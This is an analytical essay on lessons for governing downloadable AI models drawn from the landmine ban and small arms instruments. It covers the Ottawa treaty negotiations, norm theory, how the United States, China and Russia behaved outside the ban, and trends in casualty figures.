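# Governing widely available AI models: lessons from the landmine and small arms regimes

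## What is being compared: landmines, small arms and open AI models

Landmines and small arms are cheap, last for decades, and reach rebels and criminals as well as armies. Between 1997 and 2013 governments agreed four main international instruments on them, and in each case some or all of the largest military powers either stayed outside or helped to keep the rules weak. AI models that anyone can download are hard to govern for similar reasons. Copies cost almost nothing, nobody has a list of who holds them, and the countries whose companies build the most capable models may refuse to be bound. The results of the weapons rules are therefore some guide to what rules on such models could achieve, at least where the weapons and the models are alike.

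### The terms

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. Typically, it is a small charge buried in a footpath, which explodes under the next person who walks there. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's teaching unit *Anti-personnel landmines* counts these mines among the simplest and most common weapons and says they can stay active for decades. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* of such mines, or Mine Ban Treaty, bans them.

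Article 1 of the treaty reads as a total ban, but the definitions in Article 2 leave out mines meant for vehicles, even those with a device that sets them off when somebody tampers with them. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest that the drafters put the exceptions in the definitions because a complete prohibition does more to stigmatise a weapon. Stigma here means the damage to a government's reputation from having or using something that most others condemn.

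The usual definitions for guns come from the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), or International Tracing Instrument. It defines small arms as weapons for one user, such as assault rifles, and light weapons as those for a crew of two or three, though one person can operate some of them, such as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile launchers. Tracing means following an illicit weapon from its maker or importer, through the supply chain, to the point where it became illicit. When police find a rifle at a crime scene, they should be able to identify the factory from the serial number and the first buyer from the factory's records.

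The Mine Ban Treaty is legally binding, so a member that lays mines breaks international law. A state that ignores the Tracing Instrument, which is only politically binding, breaks a promise but no law. The wording reflects this difference. Each member of the Mine Ban Treaty "undertakes never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, whereas the Tracing Instrument leaves the method of marking guns to each state as "a national prerogative". Scharre and Lamberth conclude that legal status has little or no bearing on success. States broke binding treaties when they used gas in the First World War, but they have kept to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985 on exports that could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. The conclusion rests on historical cases, and a different choice of cases might have softened it.

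A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct, and it can influence even states that never signed a treaty containing it. One example is the revulsion against poison as a weapon, which is far older than any modern treaty. Norms are hard to observe because fear of retaliation can produce the same restraint. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could respond in kind.

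The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model and end their access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a downloaded model on its old discharge letters so that the model drafts new ones in the same form. The original developer has no control over this and usually cannot find out about it.

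### Why the nuclear model fits badly

Many proposals for international control of AI are modelled on the control of nuclear weapons rather than landmines or small arms. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and other writers have adapted Cold War deterrence or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed this literature in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) and found 43 studies in English that draw lessons about AI from the nuclear case. They deal with the early control of a transformative technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

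Hatz writes that nuclear models "appear dominant", particularly in proposals about global catastrophe and international security, and cites two earlier surveys of governance proposals in support. The figure of 43 can't show whether they dominate, because Hatz selected the studies for using the nuclear comparison. Many of them also mix it with others, such as civil aviation, finance or the UN's climate panel. Two prominent initiatives that Hatz names, the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, draw instead on product safety law and ideas of responsible innovation. The nuclear model seems to lead in writing about security and catastrophe but to have much less influence on the rules that governments have adopted.

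One reason the nuclear non-proliferation model works poorly for cheap, widespread items is that it depends on controlling materials. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make, so whoever controls the material has considerable control over who gets the bomb. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only while outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. Rifles and mines are harder to control because factories in many countries can make them, and the weapons already in circulation would last for decades even if every factory closed. Published model weights are harder still to control, because anyone who has the file can copy it and keep the original.

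The number of governments that have to agree is another difficulty. The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had complicated rules, but they needed only two parties, and each could check the other's missiles by satellite. Scharre and Lamberth find that control becomes harder as a weapon spreads, because more states have to join before a limit can work. Checking also becomes harder, because satellites cannot count the rifles in a barn or the copies of a model on private computers. The Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate. Under the treaty text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, members report their stocks and minefields to the UN by 30 April each year. If one member suspects another, a meeting of members can send up to nine experts to investigate, but only if a majority votes for it or the suspected state invites them.

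Nuclear weapons also differ in how much a single breach matters. A state either has the bomb or lacks it, as the AI Frontiers commentary puts it, and even an old, crude bomb changes that state's position in the world. One more crate of rifles changes very little. A rule that stops half the rifles may therefore be well worth having, while a non-proliferation rule that stops only half the would-be nuclear powers looks like a disaster. The commentary groups AI with machine guns and engines because AI's value rises gradually with performance. If that is right, imperfect rules deserve more attention than the nuclear comparison would suggest. But this may change, because a breakthrough to superintelligence could, as the commentary acknowledges, give its creator a lasting lead.

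The nuclear comparison still partly holds for the training stage. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and a handful of firms dominate the supply, so several of the studies in Hatz's review treat chips as the counterpart of uranium. Controls on chips act before a model exists. According to work on computing power that Hatz reviews, the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and may undermine controls on hardware. Hatz nonetheless defends the analogy because finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Comparisons with mines and rifles deserve the same defence. They will need it because the commentary objects that AI is "not a weapon at all", which counts against every comparison with arms. Governments could outlaw the anti-personnel mine because it has only one purpose, whereas a model that drafts discharge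 letters has a great many.

### The four instruments and who is in them

| Instrument | Adopted | Legal status | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 (in force 1999) | Legally binding | Out | Out | Out |
| UN Programme of Action on small arms | 2001 | Politically binding | In | In | In |
| International Tracing Instrument | 2005 | Politically binding | In | In | In |
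| Arms Trade Treaty | 2013 (in force 2014) | Legally binding | Signed, later renounced | Out | In since 2020 |

The Mine Ban Treaty has the most demanding requirements. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their minefields within ten, according to *Treaty in Detail* by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition behind the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly survey of mine use and casualties, counted 166 countries bound by the treaty and 31 outside it. Membership fell from that peak in December 2025, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

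The Programme of Action, which a UN conference adopted in July 2001, is a list of measures against the illicit trade in small arms. The Tracing Instrument grew out of it. The broader Arms Trade Treaty sets standards for international sales of conventional arms and aims to prevent diversion, the passage of a legally made or held weapon into unauthorised hands. In August 2026 the head of the treaty's secretariat reported that it had 118 members, including 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters (Solmirano, 2026, *Status of Participation*). The United States, the largest exporter, is not a member.

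"Stayed out" covers several different positions in this table. The United States, China and Russia all refused to join the Mine Ban Treaty and have no legal obligations under it, but their positions on the Arms Trade Treaty differ. The General Assembly adopted that treaty in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to the Arms Trade Treaty's *Treaty Status* page. The United States voted in favour and signed, but the Senate never ratified the treaty, and in 2019 the US government told the UN that it no longer intended to join. China and Russia both abstained from the vote. China joined in 2020, but Russia has not joined.

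Every large power takes part in the two politically binding instruments, but taking part means less than joining a treaty. No parliament has to ratify anything, and because decisions are made by consensus, every participant has a veto and the text contains only what the least willing government will accept. A power that dislikes a rule can do more to limit it from inside such a process than by walking away. The United Nations text on tracing reflects this. States agree to mark imported guns "to the extent possible", and they may refuse to answer a tracing request on grounds of national security. Anyone designing rules on AI therefore faces two risks. Major powers may stay out, or they may take part and weaken the rules, which a full list of participants would not reveal.

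### Judging whether a rule worked

Scharre and Lamberth call arms control successful when it restrains what states do. For weapons that armed groups also hold, and that kill mostly civilians, this is too narrow. Any of these rules has to face four questions:

- Did members comply?
- Did states outside the treaty change their behaviour?
- Did non-state actors, meaning any person or group that is not a government, lose access?
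- Did harm fall?

The answers to these questions can differ, since a treaty may do nothing for people in a country that never joined, even if all its members obey it. All four questions are also hard to answer because they are about what the rule changed, and one can only guess what would have happened without it.

Compliance is better evidence that a treaty works when a member gives up something it would otherwise have kept. Tonga joined the Mine Ban Treaty in June 2025, and there is no sign that it wanted to lay mines. If it never lays any, it will have complied perfectly, but the treaty will probably have made no difference. The five countries that decided to leave cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. For them, complying had begun to mean giving something up, so they are a harder test of the treaty than Tonga.

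The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, holds that a ban can hardly count as a success if most countries ratify it but those that make or use the weapon do not. Changes by countries outside the treaty therefore matter a great deal. But an army in one of those countries may let its stock of mines run down because it fears condemnation, or because it has found something that works better. What officials said at the time may help to show which reason applies, and so may the army's treatment of similar weapons that no treaty covers.

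An armed group may have fewer factory-made mines because governments destroyed their stockpiles, because its money ran out, or because it has learned to make its own. Only the first could be credited to the treaty. An increase in mine use is just as hard to interpret. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit Ban Treaty* reports that both the army and armed groups in Myanmar used more mines in 2024. Myanmar never joined the treaty, so the increase shows the limits of the treaty's reach but provides little evidence about its effect on members.

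Harm is the most important question, but casualty figures depend on wars as much as on rules. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the highest total since 2020. That is about a tenth more than the 6,270 of the year before. Human Rights Watch points to new use, production and acquisition of mines, while ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. Both explanations can be true. The end of a war can also raise the total. Syrians who went home after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government faced a growing risk from unexploded ordnance, which the casualty count includes along with mines. A lower total would not prove that the ban had worked, since there might only have been fewer wars that year. A better test would compare treaty members with similar countries outside the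 treaty, or mine casualties with deaths from other weapons in the same conflict.

AI models require the same guess. A company that withholds its weights prevents very little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model a few months later.

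## How the landmine ban was made without the United States, Russia and China

In 1992 six non-governmental organisations (NGOs), including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They wanted governments to completely give up a weapon that most armies regarded as ordinary equipment.

Before the ban, governments took smaller steps. According to a 2017 chronology from the secretariat of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, France said it would stop exporting mines, Italy suspended production and transfers, and the UN General Assembly adopted an American proposal for national bans on exports. France also asked for a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, booby traps and some other weapons.

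The review, which worked by consensus, ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with tighter rules on mines but no ban, although more than 40 states already favoured one. In their history *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998), who were in the Red Cross delegation at the later treaty negotiations, regard the result as proof of the limits of consensus. The definition in the new rules also had a loophole. It covered mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near, and the Red Cross feared that governments would claim some other primary purpose for mines plainly meant for people.

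The other obvious venue was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 61 members also decide by consensus. According to Kamnerdrat's *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026), a paper on the Thai foreign ministry's website, the United States, France and Britain preferred it because of the consensus rule.

### Canada's invitation

Canada responded by holding a strategy conference in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996 for governments that favoured a ban. Fifty took part and 24 more sent observers. In the closing speech, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, asked every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, which left fourteen months to write one. The Campaign, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General backed the proposal at once, but it surprised the governments at the conference. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a full ban by then.

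Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks. In December 1996 the General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to "pursue vigorously" a binding ban. Delegates from 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, and in April delegates from 121 countries met in Bonn to argue about how to check compliance.

The Brussels meeting in June did most to settle the outcome. Of the 156 states that attended, 97 signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Only states that had endorsed the declaration could vote in the final negotiations, though the others could attend as observers. Opponents could therefore listen and lobby, but they no longer had the veto they held in the consensus forums.

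### Oslo and the exceptions the United States wanted

The final conference opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned for mine victims. Maslen and Herby think press attention after Diana's death helped. They also give much of the credit to the chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, who finished in less than the allotted three weeks.

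When delegations could not reach consensus, the rules allowed a decision by a two-thirds majority. Nobody ever called a vote, according to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), a detailed report on the conference. Instead, Selebi judged where most delegations stood and moved on. The voting rule still mattered because delegations could predict how a vote would go. African states, including heavily mined countries such as Angola and Mozambique, made up about a third of the participants. Together they could keep any American proposal from winning a two-thirds majority, and the United States eventually withdrew when it knew it would lose.

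The United States had decided only in August to take full part, and its main concern was Korea. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, 27 miles from Seoul. The mines there lay in a marked zone without villages, so in Clinton's view they added nothing to the humanitarian problem. The American delegation first asked for an exemption for Korea. When that failed, it asked to delay some of the treaty's obligations for nine years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

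The United States also wanted to keep anti-tank weapons that scatter anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank ones to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path. The draft treaty allowed tamper devices on anti-tank mines only if they were part of the mine, connected to it or underneath it. The United States wanted to add the words "or near", which would have made the loose anti-personnel mines count as permitted devices and saved three American systems. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Clinton still had a real grievance, because the treaty outlawed the American way of protecting anti-tank mines while permitting other countries' way.

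The Americans also wanted a right to leave the treaty if they were attacked. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of these requests. Jean Chrétien, the Canadian prime minister, telephoned Clinton late one night to suggest dropping every request except the one for a long deferral. The Campaign denounced even that proposal.

Most delegations doubted that concessions would achieve much. China and Russia were not going to sign any clear ban, so a text weak enough for the United States to sign would still not have brought them in. Giving one country an exception would have made it hard to refuse others. Venezuela, for example, wanted to keep the right to lay mines when its security was seriously threatened, which would have lifted the ban just when an army wants mines. Axworthy said that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

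Clinton announced on 17 September that the United States would not sign. The conference adopted the treaty the next day with the support of 89 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*. In October the Campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize, and on 3 and 4 December 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. It had the 40 ratifications it needed by September 1998 and entered into force on 1 March 1999. No earlier multilateral arms treaty had taken effect faster, according to the Canadian Library of Parliament, which Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes the treaty as the first complete ban under humanitarian law on a weapon already in widespread use.

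### What members promise

Each member promises never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and never to help anyone else do so. It may keep some for training people to find and clear mines, and several governments said when they adopted the text that one or two thousand would be enough. The final definition closed the 1996 loophole by leaving out the word "primarily". It also covers home-made devices that work as anti-personnel mines.

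The other duties changed a good deal between the first Austrian draft and the final text, as Maslen and Herby describe:

| Subject | First draft, 1996 | Final treaty, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying stockpiles | 1 year, with a possible extra year | 4 years |
| Clearing mined land | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | 10 years, with extensions of up to 10 years at a time |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice | 6 months' notice, and no exit during a war |
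| Reservations | None | None |

The negotiators compromised on deadlines but hardly at all on the ban itself. Mozambique may have had as many as 3 million mines in the ground, and deminers had removed only 30,000 in five years, so a rigid deadline would have put it in breach whatever it did. Some states therefore wanted the treaty to require only clearance "as soon as possible". The Red Cross objected that this would remove the urgency, and proposed the arrangement now in Article 5, under which a country that needs longer than ten years must explain why to the other members, who vote on the request.

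The main check on members is their own yearly report to the UN, the first of which is due within 180 days of joining. Germany had wanted stronger checks, while Mexico at first opposed any verification. The Red Cross advised governments not to let this dispute delay the ban, because earlier weapons bans had included no verification and states had largely kept to them. Reporting could also bring countries outside help with removing their mines, and Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, said that Central American countries were eager to share information for this reason. Article 6 requires members to give such help if they are able to.

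A reservation lets a state join a treaty while exempting itself from part of it. Several states at Oslo wanted to permit reservations in wartime, but the others refused. Article 20 of the text that UNMAS publishes allows a member to leave, but the member must explain its reasons and wait six months. If it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. A government that thinks it may need mines must therefore leave while it is still at peace, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have done.

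### Why it worked

The political scientist Richard Price offered an early explanation in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). In his account, campaigners made mines a public issue by publishing evidence of the harm, and they built networks that reached inside governments. They also tied the ban to older rules that states already accepted, which Price calls grafting. Finally, they shifted the burden of proof to the weapon's defenders by demanding that any government that wanted to keep its mines justify itself in public.

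Much of what happened fits this account. Kamnerdrat recounts how Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch used field data from Cambodia to show that most casualties were civilians, and presented mines as a public health issue when governments had treated them as a military one. At least four delegations at Oslo (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included someone from an NGO.

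Grafting the ban onto existing law led to a fight over the treaty's preamble. The law of war already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the United States and Britain did not want the text to imply that mines are such a weapon. They lost, and the preamble bases the ban partly on the principle that "a distinction must be made between civilians and combatants".

Clinton had to justify his refusal to sign the treaty when he spoke to reporters on 17 September. One asked whether it was painful to be in the company of Russia, China, Iran and Iraq. "We're not in their company," Clinton replied, and pointed to the 1.5 million mines that the United States had already destroyed. He had just ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives to landmines by 2003 for everywhere except Korea, and by 2006 for Korea. The campaign did not get the United States to sign, but without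 it Clinton would have had little reason to make such promises.

Price focuses mainly on what campaigners did, while the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), focus more on how governments influence one another. They say a norm's life cycle begins when a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, a cascade begins, in which other governments join because they want to be respectable members of international society, even without pressure at home. In the last stage, internalisation, the norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone questions it.

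In their view, the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and it also matters which states adopt it. They date the tipping point for landmines to May 1997, when about 60 states supported a ban. France's and Britain's decisions to support the ban that year carried special weight because both countries produced mines. In France, Handicap International had caused so much public anger over civilian injuries that the government gave up on the Conference on Disarmament and backed the Ottawa process.

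But a tipping point is much easier to identify afterwards than to predict. Axworthy's deadline could also explain some of the rush, since governments often put off a decision until they have to make it.

Price, like Finnemore and Sikkink, treats opposition from great powers as an obstacle that a campaign has to overcome. Margarita Petrova, who compares the landmine treaty with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, argues that a norm can gain support because great powers oppose it. The Oslo conference provides some support for her argument. If it had needed the United States to agree, it would probably have accepted at least one of the exceptions, and some delegates seem to have enjoyed proceeding without the Americans. Selebi complained to reporters that CNN always presented the world as if it had one capital.

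*Norms Without the Great Powers* (Adam Bower, 2017) argues that a treaty can change what counts as proper conduct even for states that reject it. The book examines the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court, neither of which the United States, Russia or China has joined. In Bower's account, such a treaty gives most governments a clear legal standard for judging every state, and the great powers cannot easily dismiss it as foreign because it builds on the wider law of war, which they accept.

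Some earlier weapons bans lacked full support at first. Two major powers voted in 1899 against a ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, and some states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas. Maslen and Herby point out that the great majority of states nevertheless observed both. The main countries outside the mine treaty also largely avoided using mines for years, according to Global Rift, though Russia has since laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine.

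### What made landmines an easier case

Similar campaigns against other weapons have failed, so good campaigning cannot fully explain the landmine ban. In *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, Krause (2014) reviewed efforts ranging from landmines to nuclear disarmament and identified the key ingredients as uncertainty about policy, a chance to redefine the issue, significant resources and strategic partners. Some features of landmines also helped.

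The most important reason the ban could be made without these countries was probably that mines had limited military value. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study by a retired British brigadier that the Red Cross published in 1996, concluded from past wars that mines had seldom made a decisive difference. Clinton's deadlines implied that the Pentagon could replace them within nine years, even in Korea, although analysts cited by the Los Angeles Times thought the search for a substitute unpromising. A government that believed it could manage without mines had less to fear from a ban.

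The harm from landmines was also easy to see. Clinton put the number of people killed or maimed at more than 25,000 a year, and campaigners could show photographs and hospital records. Kamnerdrat contrasts this with the campaign against autonomous weapons, which started in 2013 and has yet to win a treaty. Opponents can call that campaign alarmist because the harm it warns of is mostly in the future. But it has also suffered from internal quarrels and weaker government partners, so the comparison can't show how much visible victims matter. Visible victims are not strictly necessary for a ban. Maslen and Herby note that by 1998 states had agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons in advance.

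A total ban was simple to explain. The 1996 rules had a complicated technical annex on which mines were acceptable, but anyone could understand "never under any circumstances". A journalist who found a freshly laid anti-personnel mine did not need an expert to know whether the rule allowed it. The treaty was less absolute than the posters suggested, because anti-vehicle mines remained legal and some of them could also injure people. The Red Cross said it would keep monitoring them for this reason.

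Commercial interests seem to have been a minor obstacle. Mines are cheap and can be made without a large factory. France and Italy had restricted their own trade before a treaty required it. Every exception the United States sought at Oslo concerned military operations, not the protection of manufacturers. This evidence is indirect, since companies can lobby in private. But an industry with much to lose would probably have had a more visible influence on the negotiations.

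### Did governments give up anything they needed?

If mines had so little military value, governments may have given up only what they hardly needed. The list of expected members supports this sceptical reading. The Arms Control Association noted in 1997 that nearly three-quarters of the expected signatories had no mine problem of their own. Those likely to stay out included India, Pakistan, both Koreas, Israel, Syria, Egypt and Iran, as well as many of the main producers, whose armies considered mines essential. American officials often pointed out that more than half the members of the Conference on Disarmament had made no commitment to sign, and that these countries accounted for at least half of the world's past activity with mines.

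One reply is that military need is partly a matter of opinion, which the campaign changed. Governments had controlled most of the information about what mines could do in battle until NGOs began to publish their own technical assessments. France and Britain, which produced mines and had preferred a forum where they could veto a ban, came to support the ban in little more than a year. Several signatories, such as Angola, Cambodia, Bosnia and Croatia, had also fought wars so recently that their armies may still have had a use for mines. The offer of help with clearance may have made signing worthwhile for them.

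Better evidence comes from the eleven weeks between Oslo and the signing. In September Velin listed Japan, Spain and Venezuela among the participants that might not sign, and the Arms Control Association expected Greece to stay out. Estimates of the number of signatories ranged from 70 to just over 100. In December all four countries signed, as did Australia, which had also been undecided. Their military situation can hardly have changed, but they now knew that most of their allies and neighbours would sign. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory would predict roughly this result, which is hard to explain if governments were considering only their military needs.

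The pressure seems to have worked on governments that had some use for mines but could manage without them. It did not work on those that expected to need mines against an invasion, such as India, Pakistan, Israel and the two Koreas, which have never joined.

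## How states outside the landmine ban behaved, and why five members left

Supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty often claim that it restrains even the governments that refused to sign it. What those governments say is poor evidence for this, because a government can praise a ban without giving anything up. Their record of making, selling and laying mines is better evidence, especially in wars where mines would have been useful to them.

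### The United States

American conduct provides the best support for the claim. US forces operated for nearly 30 years without anti-personnel mines, according to Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. They last laid them in quantity in the Gulf War of 1991, and the only known exception since then is a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Official policy was much less steady:

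| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Stops exports |
| 1997 | Clinton | Refuses to sign the treaty but orders a search for alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Gives up the aim of joining, promises to stop using persistent mines after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | Ends production, and ends use everywhere except Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allows self-destructing mines anywhere |
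| 2022 | Biden | Restores the limit to Korea and rules out exports |
| 2024 | Biden | Sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Cancels Biden's policy and lifts the geographic limit again |

A persistent mine has no mechanism to destroy or disable itself, so it stays dangerous until somebody clears it or treads on it.

The United States came closest to the treaty under Obama. In June 2014 officials said they were "diligently" looking for solutions that would "ultimately" let the country join, as Just Security reported at the time. Trump's first administration reversed this in 2020 and let regional commanders approve mines in "exceptional circumstances". Asked what those were, a defence official replied that "war is exceptional". Biden returned to Obama's position in June 2022 (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022, *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*). Under the new policy, the United States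 also promised not to help anyone outside Korea do what the treaty forbids.

Biden broke that promise on 20 November 2024 by announcing that Ukraine, a treaty member, would receive American anti-personnel mines. A second transfer followed on 2 December. According to Landmine Monitor, the US government never disclosed the types or numbers of mines. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, explained that Russia was now leading its attacks with soldiers on foot. He said the Ukrainians had "a need for things that can help slow down that effort" (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*).

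The current US policy dates from a memo that Pete Hegseth, secretary of the renamed defence department, signed on 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025). Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier" for troops who may be outnumbered. Commanders may use them anywhere in the world "when necessary for mission success in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and do not have to tell the secretary until afterwards. The armed forces may destroy old mines only if they no longer work or are unsafe. Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026, and the memo's rules apply until he signs a replacement. On 6 April, Human Rights Watch was still asking what the policy was, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026).

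The United States' promise not to use persistent mines has survived every policy change since 2010. Under the memo, every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that disables it. This policy is in some respects stricter than the international rules of 1996, which the United States accepts. It is also close to what American negotiators wanted at Oslo, where they argued that short-lived mines were a different and lesser problem. The United States has limited the danger that its mines pose to civilians after a war, but it has never accepted that the weapon itself is wrong.

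### Was it the norm or a lack of need?

American restraint has an obvious military explanation. Since 1991 the United States has mostly fought far from home against weaker enemies, with control of the air and troops who had to keep moving, so it has had little use for minefields. Until 2020, successive governments insisted on keeping the option of using mines only in Korea, where they expected a mass attack by land, which is roughly what a purely military explanation would predict.

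The transfers to Ukraine allow a closer test, because the supplier, the recipient and the war were the same but the weapons differed. The United States first sent anti-tank mines, which no treaty bans. In July 2023 it began sending cluster munitions, which a 2008 convention bans, though neither the United States nor Ukraine had joined it. It sent anti-personnel mines last, almost 33 months into the full-scale war, and Ukraine had promised never to acquire them. A State Department spokesperson openly distinguished between the two kinds of mine and said that anti-tank mines had been going to Ukraine "for some time".

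The order of the transfers matches the strength of the bans, which suggests that the norm delayed the last one. But Russian tactics had also changed. Anti-tank mines were the obvious need against the armoured columns of 2022, while Austin explained the last transfer as a response to infantry. Both the norm and the change in tactics probably played a part, but the norm did not prevent the transfer once American officials thought the need was serious.

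Something similar may have happened in Iran in March 2026. Iranian state media showed mines near Shiraz that three weapons experts identified as the BLU-91/B, an American anti-tank type, according to CBS News. The United States is the only country in that war known to have the Gator system, which drops them. US Central Command declined to comment, and CBS News could not verify the images independently. Gator normally scatters anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank ones, the kind of mixture the American delegation tried to protect at Oslo. If the Americans loaded only anti-tank mines, they held back the banned type with no legal duty to do so, but photographs of some of the mines cannot rule out that they dropped both types.

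The norm against landmines may have influenced American aid spending more than American weapons policy. In 2024 the United States was among the three largest donors to mine clearance and related work, along with Germany and the European Union, even though it would not renounce landmines itself. In 2025 it froze this funding for the whole sector (UN News, 2025). A member state could also have frozen its aid, but members have at least accepted a duty to help if they can.

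### China and Russia

China discloses little, so its motives are harder to judge. Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition lists it among 12 countries that develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, though it is not known to be making any now. Earlier editions estimated China's stockpile at 110 million mines, until Chinese officials gave a figure below 5 million in 2014. In 1996, China promised to stop exporting mines that did not meet that year's international rules.

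Some of these changes may have happened without the norm, because old mines deteriorate and an army that is buying missiles and drones may see no point in replacing them. Exports have a separate explanation. By 2025 the treaty barred 166 countries from buying anti-personnel mines, so a Chinese manufacturer had few lawful customers left, whatever Chinese officials thought of the weapon. The treaty reduced sales through its members' compliance, and this effect would weaken if many of them started buying again. The trade has not stopped entirely, as Iran was recently advertising anti-personnel mines for export.

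Russia is the clearest case of a state the ban failed to restrain. Landmine Monitor reports that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022, causing hundreds of casualties. Global Rift reports that almost a quarter of Ukraine may be contaminated with mines and unexploded munitions. Russia is also one of four countries that seem to be actively producing or developing anti-personnel mines, along with India, Myanmar and South Korea. Neither concern for its reputation nor the objections of most governments visibly changed how it fought. It was holding a long front against an enemy that was trying to break through, which is when mines are most useful to an army.

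Some smaller states outside the ban have behaved in the same way. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the first Landmine Monitor report in 1999. North Korea has planted an estimated 960,000 mines along its border with the South since 2024, according to South Korean figures reported in *North Korea planted 960,000 landmines along border since 2024, Seoul says* (Ali, 2026). South Korea has an interest in stressing the threat, but even a much lower number would be large-scale mining. Iran has reportedly laid mines on its borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan.

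Military need therefore explains most of why some states outside the ban used mines and others did not. The ban probably delayed the American transfers, and it certainly reduced the number of lawful buyers. It affected outside states most when they had little to gain from mines.

### The number of casualties

The ban was meant to reduce the number of people killed and maimed, and for a long time it seemed to be working. Landmine Monitor recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013, the lowest level so far. Recording was patchier in the early years, so the real fall was probably larger. Wars in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and elsewhere then pushed the annual total above 8,000 in 2016. It dropped below 5,000 in 2022 and has risen every year since.

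Casualties totalled 6,279 in 2024, including nine people whose fate was not recorded, and 6,929 in 2025. At least 1,955 people died and 4,930 were injured in 2025, according to *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties, and about half of those civilians were children. Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* reports 165,724 recorded casualties from 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year. The 2025 total was a little above that average and about twice the lowest annual total.

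Besides the anti-personnel mines that the treaty bans, these totals include casualties from anti-vehicle mines, the remains of cluster munitions and other explosives left behind by fighting, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026). Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of the casualties in 2024, about a quarter. Improvised mines caused 2,077, but armed groups often make these, so a government cannot stop their use by giving up its own stockpile.

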